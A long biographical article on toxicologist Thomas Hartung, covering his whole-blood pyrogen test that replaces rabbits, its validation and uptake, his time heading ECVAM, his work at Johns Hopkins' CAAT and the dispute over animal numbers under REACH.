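# Thomas Hartung: from alternatives to animal testing to organoid intelligence

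## Training in Germany and the blood test that replaces rabbits

Thomas Hartung is a German toxicologist and pharmacologist who has spent most of his career looking for alternatives to animal tests. He and his mentor, Albrecht Wendel, invented a test that uses human blood instead of live rabbits to detect fever-causing contaminants in medicines. He later headed the European Union's centre for assessing such alternatives. In 2009 he moved to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore to direct its Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, and there he proposed organoid intelligence, the use of lab-grown human brain tissue for computing. In *Pyrogen Testing Revisited*, Hartung (2021) wrote that he had often called the blood test his "claim to fame".

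Regulators have long asked makers of drugs and chemicals for animal tests because a whole animal may react to a hazard nobody thought to look for. But the tests are expensive and make animals suffer, and a rabbit or a rat may react differently from a person. In 1959 the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed replacing animal experiments, reducing the number of animals used, and refining procedures so that animals suffer less. These aims became known as the Three Rs, and a 1986 European directive on laboratory animals took them up.

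A regulator who drops an old test takes a risk with patients' safety, so even a promising replacement must be validated first. Validation is the formal process that establishes whether a test gives reproducible and relevant results for a stated purpose. Typically, several laboratories follow the same written protocol to test the same coded samples, without knowing what they contain. A statistician then compares the laboratories' results with one another and with the samples' actual contents. Because validation covers only the stated purpose, a test can pass for one kind of contaminant and remain unproven for another, as Hartung's did.

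Hartung studied biochemistry, human medicine, and mathematics and informatics at Tübingen, Konstanz, Hagen, Freiburg and Cologne, according to Technology Networks' *Thomas Hartung, PhD*. For his doctorate, in 1991, he developed a co-culture of liver cells (different cell types grown together) for studying inflammation without animals. By 1994 he was working in the department that Wendel headed at Konstanz. The University of Konstanz's *Hon.-Prof. Dr. Thomas Hartung* still lists him as an honorary professor who lectures on pharmacology and toxicology.

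### Rabbits and horseshoe crabs

A pyrogen is a contaminant, usually from microbes, that causes fever when injected. Sterilising a drug kills the bacteria but can leave fragments of them behind, which can cause fever, organ failure and shock if they enter the bloodstream (Schindler, von Aulock and colleagues, 2009, *Development, validation and applications of the monocyte activation test for pyrogens*). The problem became urgent with Salvarsan, the first effective drug for syphilis, which doctors had to inject. In 1911 a physician traced patients' fevers to contaminated distilled water in the preparation, and the first rabbit test followed a year later.

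The procedure has changed little in outline. *Validation of the Monocyte Activation Test* (2025), a paper from the testing company Microcoat, Roche and the University Hospital in Tübingen, describes how a technician injects the product into at least three rabbits and follows their temperature for three hours. If one rabbit's temperature rises by 0.6 °C or more, technicians test more rabbits, up to twelve in all, to confirm the result. The test shows whether the batch passes or fails, but not how much pyrogen it contains.

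Rabbits also give unreliable results. In *The Human Whole Blood Pyrogen Test*, Hartung (2015) reports data from 171 control animals at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German authority for vaccines and blood products. For endotoxin in plain saline, the rabbit test flagged 88% of contaminated samples (its sensitivity) but cleared only 58% of clean ones (its specificity). The test cannot be used for some drugs, because sedatives lower body temperature, chemotherapy poisons the animals, and a short-lived radioactive drug decays too soon. Rabbits respond strongly to endotoxin, which comes from the outer membrane of Gram-negative bacteria, but they respond less than people do to material from Gram-positive bacteria.

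The first successful replacement came from the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, whose blood clots on contact with endotoxin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out conditions for using the Limulus test on finished products in 1977. The test is cheap, fast and very sensitive, and by 2015 it accounted for more than 90% of pyrogen testing. But it detects only endotoxin, so a drug contaminated by Gram-positive bacteria passes. It also gives false alarms for glucans, which occur in fungi and in the cellulose of some filters, and its response does not reflect how strongly different endotoxins affect the human body. In comparisons by Hartung's group, endotoxin from *Pseudomonas*, a common water bacterium, was a thousand times weaker than that of *E. coli* at stimulating human blood, while the crab reagent responded equally to both.

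### An assay he already had

Hartung knew little of this in November 1994, when he went to a small conference at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut to talk about his liver cells. There he learned that many vaccines still had to be tested on rabbits, because aluminium hydroxide, a common additive that strengthens the immune response, interferes with the Limulus test. His own laboratory already had a possible solution. Since 1992 he had been stimulating blood from volunteers and patients and measuring the signalling proteins it released, to study how drugs affect immunity. That evening, over wine, he described the idea to Franz Gruber, editor of the journal *ALTEX*, who told him to write it up. Hartung and Wendel published it there in 1995, after filing for a patent.

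To run the test, a technician mixes the sample, diluted if necessary, with human blood and incubates the mixture in pyrogen-free equipment. The blood contains monocytes, white cells with receptors for microbial material. One receptor complex binds endotoxin, while others bind pieces of Gram-positive bacteria, viruses or fungi. The monocytes then release cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system. The technician draws off the fluid and uses antibodies to measure one cytokine in it. The laboratory puts known amounts of endotoxin through the same procedure to produce a curve, then uses the curve to read the sample's result, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *Advanced Pyrogen Testing* sets out. Hartung has always preferred to measure interleukin-1β because it is part of the chain that leads to fever in the body. Others measure interleukin-6, and he doubts that the choice matters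 much.

Tests based on this principle are now called monocyte activation tests. Different versions use monocytes from fresh blood, frozen blood, white cells separated from blood, or a cell line that grows indefinitely in culture. An advantage of whole blood is that the cells stay in their own plasma and the technician handles only liquids.

Hartung modestly calls the innovation "just the combination of two well-established components". Researchers had described the release of cytokines from whole blood in 1982. In the same year another group proposed detecting pyrogens with human white cells, and in 1988 Stephen Poole and co-workers in Britain used antibodies to measure the cytokines from such cells. Hartung says he discovered much of this work only later. Patent offices in Europe, the United States and Japan still found the combination inventive enough to patent. He says the project survived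 because of the patent, since companies would not otherwise have paid to turn the method into a kit. Four firms in succession sold a kit from 1996 onwards.

In an early outside evaluation, Markus Weigandt, a doctoral student at Heidelberg, tested blood from 84 healthy donors. None of the samples released the cytokine spontaneously, and all of them responded to endotoxin. He also tested 27 commercial drugs. All of them interfered with the assay in some way, but diluting them removed the interference in every case.

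### The validation study

The European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM), part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, was interested but had no money for trials in several laboratories. Hartung therefore organised a workshop for ECVAM in January 2000 and formed a consortium of everyone in Europe who had recently proposed a new pyrogen test. The consortium included ECVAM, Konstanz, the national control authorities of Britain, Norway, the Netherlands and Germany, the drug company Novartis, and the universities of Berne and Innsbruck. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets the binding quality standards for medicines in Europe, joined without funding. The Commission paid for the study. Development and validation received a total of about €5 million from the Commission, German ministries, foundations and other public bodies, and by Hartung's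 estimate the licensed companies spent at least as much again.

Hartung could have promoted only his own assay, but he brought in his rivals. In 2021 he judged that promoting the whole family of tests had been a greater accomplishment than the original idea. Including rivals also meant that each inventor had to run the others' methods, which is a fairly good way to find out which ones work outside the laboratory that developed them.

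*International validation of novel pyrogen tests based on human monocytoid cells* (Hoffmann, Peterbauer and colleagues, 2005) reports a blind evaluation of six tests across ten laboratories, using clean and contaminated samples of 13 drugs. For the main trial, the organisers spiked ten ordinary injectable drugs, including 5% glucose solution, with different amounts of endotoxin before sending them out. At least four of the six tests met the quality criteria: two with fresh whole blood, one with separated white cells, and one with a cell line called MonoMac-6.

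The two tests that failed both used another cell line, THP-1. They had done well in the preliminary round, but in the final round one or two laboratories could not get them to work at all. MonoMac-6 performed so badly at first that the partners nearly dropped it several times, but it then gave excellent results in all three laboratories that ran it. Hartung has distrusted tumour cell lines for regulatory work ever since. The University of Konstanz ran a later "catch-up" trial in the summer of 2004, according to ECVAM's *Validation of In Vitro Pyrogenicity Tests Based on Human Monocyoid Cells* (2005). Frozen whole blood succeeded in that trial, but frozen separated cells failed. The partners agreed that the assay itself was not to blame for the failure and left that part of the trial out of the publication.

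Two national laboratories also ran the Limulus test on the study's samples. The Norwegian one reached a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 100%, and the British one 83% and 33%. Hartung's explanation is masking, in which some drugs bind endotoxin and keep the Limulus reagent from detecting it. Companies usually check for interference by adding endotoxin just before the test, when it is still easy to detect, but the study's samples had been shipped, which gave the endotoxin time to bind. The two laboratories' results differ too much to establish how good the Limulus test is, though they do suggest that the usual check makes it look more reliable than it is.

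Hoffmann and colleagues call the new blood tests more accurate than the rabbit test, but no rabbits were injected during the study, as ECVAM confirmed in 2007 to a review panel of ICCVAM, the US government committee that evaluates alternative methods. The rabbit figures came from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's existing records. Sparing the animals made ethical sense, and the blinded trial, which used samples spiked with known amounts of endotoxin, does show that the blood tests detect it. But the comparison with rabbits is weaker, so the size of the blood tests' advantage is less certain.

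The Commission also went beyond the evidence in May 2003, when it announced, before any formal verdict, that the new tests would save up to 200,000 rabbits a year and detect "all classes of pyrogens". In March 2006, ECVAM's scientific advisory committee accepted five tests as full replacements for the rabbit test in detecting Gram-negative endotoxin, subject to checks on each product. It found the evidence insufficient for other pyrogens.

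That restriction has annoyed Hartung for years, because his test was meant in large part to detect what the Limulus test misses. In 2013 his group published a review, *Evidence for the detection of non-endotoxin pyrogens*, which gathered published and unpublished data and concluded that further validation was unnecessary. By his account, the American authorities had asked for the review instead of the trial he had proposed, and then never replied to it. He also points out that regulators let the Limulus test replace rabbits for many products although it cannot detect these substances. His complaint about double standards is fair, but it is no substitute for the missing trial, and in 2021 he acknowledged that no validation study had fully settled the question. The danger is real. He cites a highly purified protein from Pfizer that passed the traditional tests and then caused adverse reactions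 in patients, one of them fatal. A different variant of the monocyte test, using modified cells, helped to identify a bacterial protein as the cause.

Japan's validation body accepted the scientific principle but wanted the tests tried on more compounds and in more laboratories. It also saw little use for them in Japan, which already relied on the Limulus method. For medical devices, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) advised keeping the rabbit test, arguing that some chemicals can raise body temperature without involving cytokines and that blood cells would miss them. Hartung grants that blood cells would probably miss such chemicals, but replies that nobody has found them causing fevers from actual devices, and that a 2018 review by other researchers came to the same view.

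### Inventor and head of the centre

Hartung had become head of ECVAM in 2002, while the study was still running, so the advisory committee of the centre he led gave the 2006 verdict on his own invention. ICCVAM's *Additional Information Requested by the Panel* (2008) reprints the committee's statement and shows how ECVAM dealt with his dual role. Independent experts assessed the dossiers before the vote. The 24 members who voted all came from outside the Commission, drawn from EU countries, industry, academia and animal welfare groups, and their decision was unanimous. Hartung is listed separately among people who took part in the consultation "but not in the endorsement process itself".

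On the same list he appears as the committee's chairman, and he signed the statement as head of unit. The reprinted statement includes no declaration of his patents or licence income. When the American panel asked for the peer review report behind the verdict, ECVAM declined to provide it at that stage, saying it had not asked the external experts for their consent. He had no vote, but outsiders could not see how the experts had reached their view, and under a stricter arrangement someone else would have chaired the committee.

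He has since disclosed his financial interest in the test, telling readers in 2015 that he had "every possible conflict of interest" and that they should take his account with a grain of salt. He says the licence fees went only to the Konstanz laboratories until Wendel retired at the end of 2008 and he himself left the Commission in early 2009, after which he personally received fees from sales of Merck-Millipore's kit. His last patent in the field ended on 10 January 2021. By this account, he did not profit personally while ECVAM was judging the test, but his old laboratories did, and their university had carried out the catch-up trial. He also argues that the patents gave nobody a monopoly, because the study had promoted unpatented variants alongside his own.

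The more reassuring evidence comes from work Hartung did not control. ICCVAM did its own review and made a similar recommendation, also limited to endotoxin. In 2018, three control laboratories in China repeated the frozen-blood trial with different products. In 2019, nine laboratories in nine countries tried 15 versions of the monocyte test on three batches of a meningitis vaccine, and 13 were more than 80% accurate.

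### From acceptance to use

The study ended in January 2003, but ECVAM's committee did not finish its review until 2006, and the European Pharmacopoeia accepted the monocyte activation test only in 2010. In 2015 Hartung put the tests' share of the market at far below 1%. The number of rabbits used for pyrogen testing in the EU had risen by about 10,000 between 2008 and 2011, to more than 170,000 a year. One reason was a new rule that extended pyrogen testing to injections of less than 25 ml, many of them oily products that the Limulus test cannot handle. There was also little marketing of the new tests and, most importantly, nobody made companies switch, even though European law requires them to use an alternative where one is reasonably available. Hartung also blames the validation bodies, including his former employer, for ending their work on a method once regulators have accepted it.

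EU pyrogen tests on rabbits then fell to 46,553 in 2015 and 35,172 in 2017, and Hartung puts the drop between 2008 and 2018 at almost 80%. Britain reported 638 such tests in 2018 and none in 2019. The German authorities announced in March 2019 that they would stop accepting the rabbit test.

It is harder to say how much of this decline is due to the blood test. Hartung credits monocyte tests in general, and admits he had hoped his own version would contribute more. He also notes that producers were switching to the Limulus test, and that some were moving their rabbit testing out of Europe, which lowers the EU count without sparing any animals. Campaigning by animal welfare groups and pressure from a partnership between the Commission and industry helped close the gap between acceptance and use.

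The European Pharmacopoeia Commission removed the rabbit test from 57 of its product standards in June 2024, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Replacement of Animal Tests* (2024). The EDQM, the Council of Europe directorate that publishes the pharmacopoeia, deleted the remaining references with effect from 1 July 2025 and withdrew the chapter describing the test on 1 January 2026. Manufacturers must now assess the risk that a product contains pyrogens other than endotoxin and choose a test accordingly. Many will still use the Limulus test or its synthetic equivalent.

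The United States has not gone so far. FDA's guidance *Pyrogen and Endotoxins Testing*, reissued in March 2026, still refers to the rabbit test as chapter 151 of the US Pharmacopeia. It names the monocyte activation test as an example of an alternative that firms may use if they validate it for each product. The US Pharmacopeia had no chapter on the method in late 2025, so a company must also validate the method in full before testing any drug with it. The Microcoat and Roche team did this, using rabbit results from published papers, and obtained FDA approval. Manufacturers that sell in both Europe and the United States therefore still have a reason to keep the older tests. Cruelty Free International's *Cell-based methods can now completely replace the cruel rabbit test* describes worldwide abolition as a goal not yet reached, even though new World Health Organization guidance rates the non-animal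 methods above the rabbit test.

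## Running the EU's validation centre, 2002 to 2008

Hartung took over ECVAM in 2002 from Michael Balls, a British zoologist and the centre's first head. The European Commission had created the centre in 1991 to establish which alternatives to animal testing worked, because the 1986 directive on laboratory animals required scientists to use alternatives whenever possible. The centre still operates in Ispra, now as EURL ECVAM. According to the Joint Research Centre, its work supports a roadmap for phasing out animal tests of chemical safety, which the Commission presented in June 2026.

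ECVAM judged methods but could not make regulators accept them. It organised trials or reviewed existing ones, and its advisory committee voted on the test. Regulators accepted a test for industrial chemicals only once it was in the EU's official collection of test methods or in a test guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 30 member countries. OECD members accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed a guideline, so a company that sells abroad has good reason to wait for one. For medicines, acceptance was up to the European Pharmacopoeia, as with the blood tests for pyrogens.

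The OECD could take years to approve a test that ECVAM had endorsed. Cronin (2005) reported in the newspaper European Voice that Hartung called 2004 a "breakthrough" year for alternatives because the OECD had approved several tests that use cells or tissue instead of live animals. *ECVAM Technical Report on the Status of Alternative Methods for Cosmetics Testing* (Zuang, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) shows that ECVAM's committee had endorsed most of these tests in 1998, including those for skin corrosion and for phototoxicity, the damage some chemicals do in combination with light. Much of the work behind the breakthrough was therefore done under Balls.

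### Two laws and a new structure

Two EU laws changed Hartung's job soon after he arrived. One would require more safety tests on chemicals, and the other would make cosmetics companies stop testing on animals, according to Times Higher Education's *How Europe intends to meet increased demand for alternatives to animal testing*.

The cosmetics law, a 2003 amendment to an older directive, banned animal tests of finished products and set deadlines for ingredients. From 2009, companies could no longer sell cosmetics newly tested on animals for acute poisoning, skin and eye irritation, genetic damage, absorption through the skin or the effects of ultraviolet light. The deadline was 2013 for tests that were harder to replace, including those for skin allergy, cancer, harm to reproduction, other effects of repeated exposure, and toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and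 excretes a substance). Lawmakers could postpone the 2013 deadline if alternatives weren't ready, but the 2009 deadline applied even if no alternative existed.

REACH, the chemicals regulation adopted in 2006, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. The larger the quantity, the more safety data they must supply. They may test on vertebrates only as a last resort, and must look at existing data and alternative methods before doing so. While the law was still a proposal, ECVAM expected it to cover more than 30,000 substances, about 6,000 of which would need extensive animal data. Hartung later published an estimate of how many animals the testing would require.

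ECVAM reorganised its staff in 2003 to prepare for both laws. Times Higher Education (2003) listed 11 "key areas", most of which covered a group of animal tests that needed replacing: systemic toxicity, topical toxicity (effects on skin and eyes), sensitisation, carcinogenicity, reproductive toxicity, toxicokinetics and ecotoxicology. Another covered biologicals such as vaccines. The rest supported this work with databases, strategic development and computer models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure.

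The centre also drew up a ten-year plan. In *Update on activities ECVAM*, Hartung put the cost of refining and validating the necessary tests at €150 million, about 30 times what public bodies had spent on the pyrogen tests. Large research consortia that included ECVAM did much of the development work. ReProTect, the consortium for reproductive toxicity, had more than 35 partners and a grant of €9 million. It split the reproductive cycle into stages such as fertility, implantation and prenatal development so that each could have its own tests. ECVAM also coordinated the Commission's side of a project to write testing strategies for REACH. More than 200 experts took part and had about 2,000 pages ready by May 2007.

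### Seven modules

A conventional validation study ran in a fixed order: a small preliminary trial, then a large blind one that had to settle reproducibility and accuracy together. That was slow, and a developer who already had good data might have to produce them again. In 2004 Hartung and his colleagues at ECVAM proposed a more flexible scheme in the journal *ATLA*. Their "modular approach" divides the evidence into seven parts:

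1. Test definition: the developers state what the test is for and why it should work, and write a protocol. They include a rule for turning a measurement into a verdict such as "irritant".
2. Within-laboratory variability: one laboratory repeats the test to see whether it gets the same result.
3. Transferability: a laboratory new to the method tries to run it.
4. Between-laboratory variability: several laboratories test the same substances and compare results.
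5. Predictive capacity: a statistician compares the test's verdicts with reference data, usually from animals.
6. Applicability domain: the developers establish for which kinds of substance the results hold.
7. Performance standards: the evaluators set benchmarks, including reference chemicals, that any similar test must meet.

Researchers could gather this evidence in any order and reuse results from earlier studies. Once every module was complete, the test went to peer review. Assessing agreement between laboratories separately from predictive capacity also saved work. A few chemicals may be enough to show that laboratories agree, and a single laboratory can test the larger number needed to measure how often the method is right.

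Under the performance standards, a company that later introduced a similar product could show that it met the benchmarks instead of repeating the whole study.

Reusing data, though, gives reviewers less control than a new trial, in which the organisers can choose the chemicals and keep the laboratories blind to what they are testing. Reviewers have to work with the studies they can find, and researchers are more likely to publish favourable results. A retrospective validation therefore depends heavily on who selects the studies and by what rules.

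### A validation without a new experiment

ECVAM tried this with the in vitro micronucleus test, which detects damage to chromosomes. When a damaged cell divides, a chromosome or a fragment of one can be left out of both new nuclei and form a tiny nucleus of its own, called a micronucleus. The technician exposes cultured cells to a chemical, gives them time to divide and counts the micronuclei under a microscope. In the established method, the chromosome aberration test, the technician also uses cultured cells but looks for breaks in the chromosomes themselves.

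Several groups had found that the newer in vitro micronucleus test agreed with the established method in more than 85% of cases, but nobody had formally validated it. *ECVAM retrospective validation of in vitro micronucleus test (MNT)* (Corvi, Albertini and colleagues, 2008) describes how a working group that included Hartung did so using existing data. The group first defined its criteria, then searched the published studies and found two that met them: a German trial of 26 chemicals in hamster cells and an international study organised by the French society for genetic toxicology. It reanalysed the raw data from both to check reproducibility, and used further published results to compare the test with the established method. The group concluded that the micronucleus test was reliable and relevant, and ECVAM's committee endorsed it in 2006.

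In *ECVAM update*, a 2007 slide set, Hartung presented this as the first validation to rely only on existing data. He said it had taken two years and that REACH had included the test within a month.

The micronucleus test was faster, but its benefit to animals was limited because it replaced another cell test. The Canadian Council on Animal Care classes that benefit as a reduction, because laboratories use the test early in a series and then need fewer animals later. How many fewer they need depends on how often the test raises false alarms. According to Zuang and colleagues, the older cell tests for genetic damage raise so many false alarms that they lead to unnecessary animal experiments. Close agreement with one of those older tests cannot show that the micronucleus test raises fewer.

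The OECD also wanted more evidence before it would adopt a guideline. Many laboratories add cytochalasin B, which stops a cell from splitting in two after its nucleus has divided, so cells with divided nuclei are easy to identify. Some leave it out, and the OECD needed new data on how those laboratories should measure whether a chemical was simply killing the cells. The OECD (2010) cited ECVAM's review when it issued the guideline, four years after the committee's endorsement.

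### Artificial skin

ECVAM ran a new trial of skin irritation tests. The Draize test, in use since the 1940s, involves putting a chemical on a rabbit's shaved skin and scoring the redness and swelling. The main candidates to replace it were EPISKIN and EpiDerm, commercial products in which human skin cells grow into a layered tissue. Companies originally developed this kind of tissue to treat burns.

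ECVAM's *Statement on the Validity of In-Vitro Tests for Skin Irritation* (2007) sets out the procedure. The technician applies the chemical for 15 minutes, leaves the tissue to recover or deteriorate for 42 hours, and then adds MTT, a dye that living cells convert into a coloured product. If half the cells or fewer have survived, the chemical counts as an irritant. In the trial, each product went to three laboratories, which used it to test 58 coded chemicals. The rabbit test had classed 25 of these as irritants and 33 as harmless. A third candidate, which used mouse skin, had dropped out after a first round with 20 chemicals.

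EPISKIN correctly identified 75% of the irritants and 81% of the harmless chemicals. When the laboratories also measured interleukin-1α, a signalling protein that damaged skin cells release, those figures became 91% and 79%. EpiDerm correctly identified 84% of the harmless chemicals but only 57% of the irritants, and the extra measurement did not help. In April 2007 the committee endorsed EPISKIN as a full replacement for the rabbit test. It accepted EpiDerm's positive results but said that negative ones might need further testing.

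The committee approved EPISKIN as a stand-alone test, although it missed a quarter of the irritants when used to measure only cell survival. It recommended the interleukin measurement only as a "useful adjunct" for confirming negative results. One reasonable defence is that almost all the chemicals misclassified in the first round were close to the legal line between irritant and harmless, where a small difference changes the label. The trial also used the rabbit test as its standard, so if a rabbit had reacted differently from a person, EPISKIN could be right about people and still be marked wrong. Leist, Hasiwa and colleagues (2012), in *Validation and quality control of replacement alternatives*, a review that Hartung co-wrote, point out that accuracy figures are meaningful only in relation to the chosen standard, which people often forget. But comparing EPISKIN with rabbits also meant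 that the trial could not show how well it predicts irritation in people.

As with the pyrogen tests, Hartung chaired the committee without voting. But one of the 17 voting members, Manfred Liebsch of Germany, had represented EpiDerm in the team that managed the trial. The less favourable verdict on EpiDerm suggests that his dual role did no harm, though a stricter procedure would have kept the roles separate.

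Other bodies then examined EPISKIN. The Commission's Scientific Committee on Consumer Products issued its *Memorandum on the in vitro test EPISKIN™ for skin irritation testing* in 2007. The EU had added the method to its official collection by 2009, and OECD experts approved a guideline in March 2010. EpiDerm's makers improved their protocol, and in 2008, after Hartung had lost his post, the committee endorsed the new version and a third skin product.

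### What the committee endorsed

The committee endorsed at least 13 methods in 2006 and 2007, counting the five pyrogen tests and the eight methods that Zuang and colleagues date to those years. Their report covers only tests relevant to cosmetics, so the total for Hartung's time is probably higher.

| Method | Endorsed | Effect on animal use |
|---|---|---|
| Five blood-cell tests for pyrogens | 2006 | Replace rabbits for detecting endotoxin |
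| SkinEthic test for skin corrosion | 2006 | Replaces rabbits |
| In vitro micronucleus test | 2006 | Replaces another cell test |
| EPISKIN test for skin irritation | 2007 | Replaces rabbits |
| Cow cornea and chicken eye tests | 2007 | Detect severe eye irritants without live animals |
| Reduced lymph node assay for skin allergy | 2007 | Halves the number of mice |
| Up-and-down and fixed dose procedures for acute poisoning | 2007 | Use fewer animals |

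ECVAM cannot take sole credit for all of these, and three still use live animals. The OECD had adopted the two procedures for acute poisoning in 2001. The American committee ICCVAM had reviewed the evidence for the two eye tests before ECVAM issued its *ESAC Statement on the Conclusions of the ICCVAM Retrospective Study* (2007). The lymph node assay measures how strongly a mouse's lymph nodes react to a chemical on its skin. ECVAM contributed a version that tests only the highest dose. Hartung reported that this version missed fewer than 1% of the substances and forecast that it would save 240,000 mice under REACH.

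Most of the successes concerned skin and eyes. These were the easiest problems, because a chemical acts directly on the tissue it touches and a small piece of tissue can replace the animal. Progress was much slower on the effects with a 2013 deadline, and fell short of the ten-year plan. The first three cell-based or chemical tests for skin allergy entered ECVAM's validation process only in 2009, and Zuang and colleagues wrote that there were still too few robust methods to replace animals in testing for the complex effects.

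Regulators were also slow to use what ECVAM had finished. *U.S. and European Acceptance of Alternative Methods 1998-2008*, a list updated in August 2008, shows that American regulators had accepted the two eye tests that year, but the EU acceptance column for them was still blank.

### The loss of the post in April 2008

In the week of 7 April 2008, the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, removed Hartung as head of ECVAM. The date comes from *Protest against the Commissions action against ECVAM* by Jens Holm (2008), a Swedish member of the European Parliament. On 11 April a group of members sent Potočnik an open letter calling the news "shocking" and urging him to reconsider, as Agence Europe (2008) reported. Holm and the Dutch member Kartika Liotard, both from the left-wing group, organised the letter. Members of the Greens and of the two largest groups, the Christian Democrats and the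 Social Democrats, were also due to sign.

Liotard set out the argument in *'Ambassador against animal tests' sent packing* (2008), published by her party, the SP. Dismissing Hartung, she said, would contradict the EU's promises to find and promote alternatives at a time when cosmetics tests were killing and harming more animals each year. The SP pointed to the centre's international prizes and said that its validation work had earned back its costs many times over. Holm sarcastically suggested that Hartung had been too competent. Hartung had spoken at a hearing the members held earlier that year, but Holm offered no evidence that this or Hartung's competence had anything to do with the decision.

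Potočnik is not known to have replied publicly to the letter, and no official reason for the removal is known. He had co-hosted the Commission's conferences on alternatives in 2005 and 2006, so he was not an obvious opponent of the work.

In a letter to Parliament on 5 May, the Commission said it was reorganising the Institute for Health and Consumer Protection, to which ECVAM belonged, and that other teams there would reinforce ECVAM's work. It also promised to check whether regulators had a use for a test before validating it, to set deadlines, and to have its directors-general take all important procedural decisions. By late 2008, the letterhead of a draft ECVAM statement listed the centre under an "In-vitro Toxicology Unit". The reorganisation may have been connected with Hartung's removal, but the commitments that Parliament recorded from the letter do not mention him.

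The Commission made those commitments in response to a wider complaint about how new tests were accepted. It was preparing a regulation listing the test methods for REACH, and had left out several that ECVAM validated in 2006 and 2007, on the grounds that regulators had not yet approved them. For three of the five tests left out, it wanted to wait for the OECD, which usually takes at least three years to produce a guideline. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission Regulation laying down test methods* (2008), passed in May by 508 votes to 6, called the acceptance procedures "opaque, slow, cumbersome and partly inappropriate". Some of the criticism also applied to ECVAM, which had spent years validating tests without anyone first making sure that regulators wanted them. Parliament let the regulation pass in return for the Commission's promises, and asked for a first update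 by the end of the year.

Hartung lost his post as head of unit but not his job, although newspapers and politicians wrote of a sacking. He stayed at the Commission for most of another year and left in early 2009. Short biographies, such as Pro Anima's *Pr. Thomas Hartung* (2023), tend not to distinguish the two events. They give his years at ECVAM as 2002 to 2008 and then his move to the United States in 2009.

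## Directing the Johns Hopkins centre from 2009

After leaving the Commission, Hartung took over the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing (CAAT), which Johns Hopkins University had founded in 1981. CAAT is part of the university's school of public health. Its staff try to change laboratory practice by working with scientists in industry, government and universities rather than by campaigning. Since 1993 it has given grants to researchers who develop non-animal tests, and it runs a summer school for people who work with laboratory animals. Unlike ECVAM, CAAT has no official role in validation, so Hartung has had to rely more on publishing, teaching and persuasion.

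Hartung also directs the centre's European branch at Konstanz with Marcel Leist. The university appointed Leist in 2006 to its first professorship for alternatives to animal testing, according to the south-west German health industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW. Leist's team developed the first cell-based toxicity test for the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The Swiss Doerenkamp-Zbinden Foundation supports the work at Konstanz, and Hartung's chair in evidence-based toxicology in Baltimore is named after it.

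Hartung's biography at the Lake Como School also lists a post in the Johns Hopkins engineering school and an affiliation with Georgetown University in Washington. He is the founding chief editor of *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, which has published more than 1,700 articles since 2018. More than 23,000 people have taken his online toxicology classes. In May 2025, in Washington, he launched the Human Exposome Moonshot Forum, which more than 60 organisations have joined. The exposome is everything a person is exposed to over a lifetime, including chemicals, diet and stress.

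### Testing the tests

Evidence-based toxicology uses methods from medicine, above all the systematic review. Reviewers set their question and inclusion criteria in advance, search for every study that fits, and assess each study's quality before drawing a conclusion. This addresses the main weakness of ECVAM's retrospective validations. CAAT hosts the secretariat of an international collaboration that promotes the approach.

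Hartung wants toxicologists to apply the same scrutiny to animal tests, many of which came into use long before anyone thought of validating them. In *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* (2019), he collected figures on how well such tests agree. When 121 rodent cancer studies were compared with repeats, the results matched in only 57% of cases, and results in rats and mice predicted each other only 53% of the time. For skin allergy, the guinea pig and mouse tests were each about 90% reproducible, but their results predicted each other only 77% of the time.

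These figures make it hard to treat animal results as the standard for judging every other method. But they do not show that cell tests would do better, which would require a comparison with effects in people. Such data are scarce because researchers cannot deliberately give volunteers toxic doses.

The second part of his programme is to change what toxicologists measure. An animal test usually records an outcome, such as a tumour or a malformed fetus. Hartung would rather identify pathways of toxicity, the chains of molecular events inside human cells that a chemical disturbs in producing that outcome. If toxicologists knew these pathways, they could test for the disturbance directly.

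He led the Human Toxome project, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to work out how to find and check such pathways. As a test case, the team exposed MCF-7 cells, a line of human breast cancer cells, to chemicals that mimic the hormone oestrogen. They measured changes in gene activity and in the small molecules that cells make and use, and developed methods for deducing pathways from these measurements. They also found that MCF-7 cells from a single frozen batch differed genetically, in ways that routine identity checks missed and that changed how the cells behaved. This must have strengthened Hartung's distrust of tumour cell lines, which dated from the pyrogen study.

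Nobody has yet produced the full catalogue of pathways that the project's name suggests. In its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026), the European Commission expects animal-free safety assessments to rely mostly on this kind of mechanistic knowledge, but lists the new scientific framework they need among its long-term actions.

### How many animals would REACH need?

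In an August 2009 *Nature* commentary, *Chemical regulators have overreached*, Hartung and the consultant chemist Costanza Rovida called for the suspension of certain toxicity tests. According to SCI, the Society of Chemical Industry, they forecast that REACH would require 54 million vertebrate animals and €9.5 billion over ten years. *Chemistry World* described this as 20 times the number of animals and six times the cost originally estimated.

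Hartung and Rovida's forecast was 20 times the Commission's 2004 estimate of 2.6 million animals, which left out the offspring born during tests of reproductive toxicity. It was only six times another estimate from the same year, which included the offspring and came to about 9 million.

They began with the Commission's own count of substances, which relied on production data from the early 1990s. They raised it by 97% for growth in the European chemical industry and by 18% for new countries joining the EU. This gave at least 12,007 substances for the first two registration deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, which covered chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities. They predicted at least 56,202 more for the 2018 deadline.

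The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers REACH, replied within days. In *New study inaccurate on the number of test animals for REACH* (2009), it accepted Hartung and Rovida's prices for individual tests but rejected most of their other assumptions. It saw no reason for the number of substances to rise in step with the economy, since a growing industry may make more of the same chemicals. It also read them as assuming that 95–100% of substances would need new tests, although companies already held data on many substances and could use read-across (predicting a chemical's hazards from test data on similar chemicals) for others.

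The two sides also disagreed about repeating tests in a second species. Hartung and Rovida assumed that 80% of substances would need this. ECHA answered that companies had to look at the first result before deciding, and would hardly ever need a second species for the two-generation study, one of the tests that use the most animals. Its director, Geert Dancet, called the forecast "thankfully very wide of the mark", and the agency stood by its figure of 9 million. Denison (2009), a scientist at the American environmental group Environmental Defense Fund, also accused Hartung and Rovida of overreaching.
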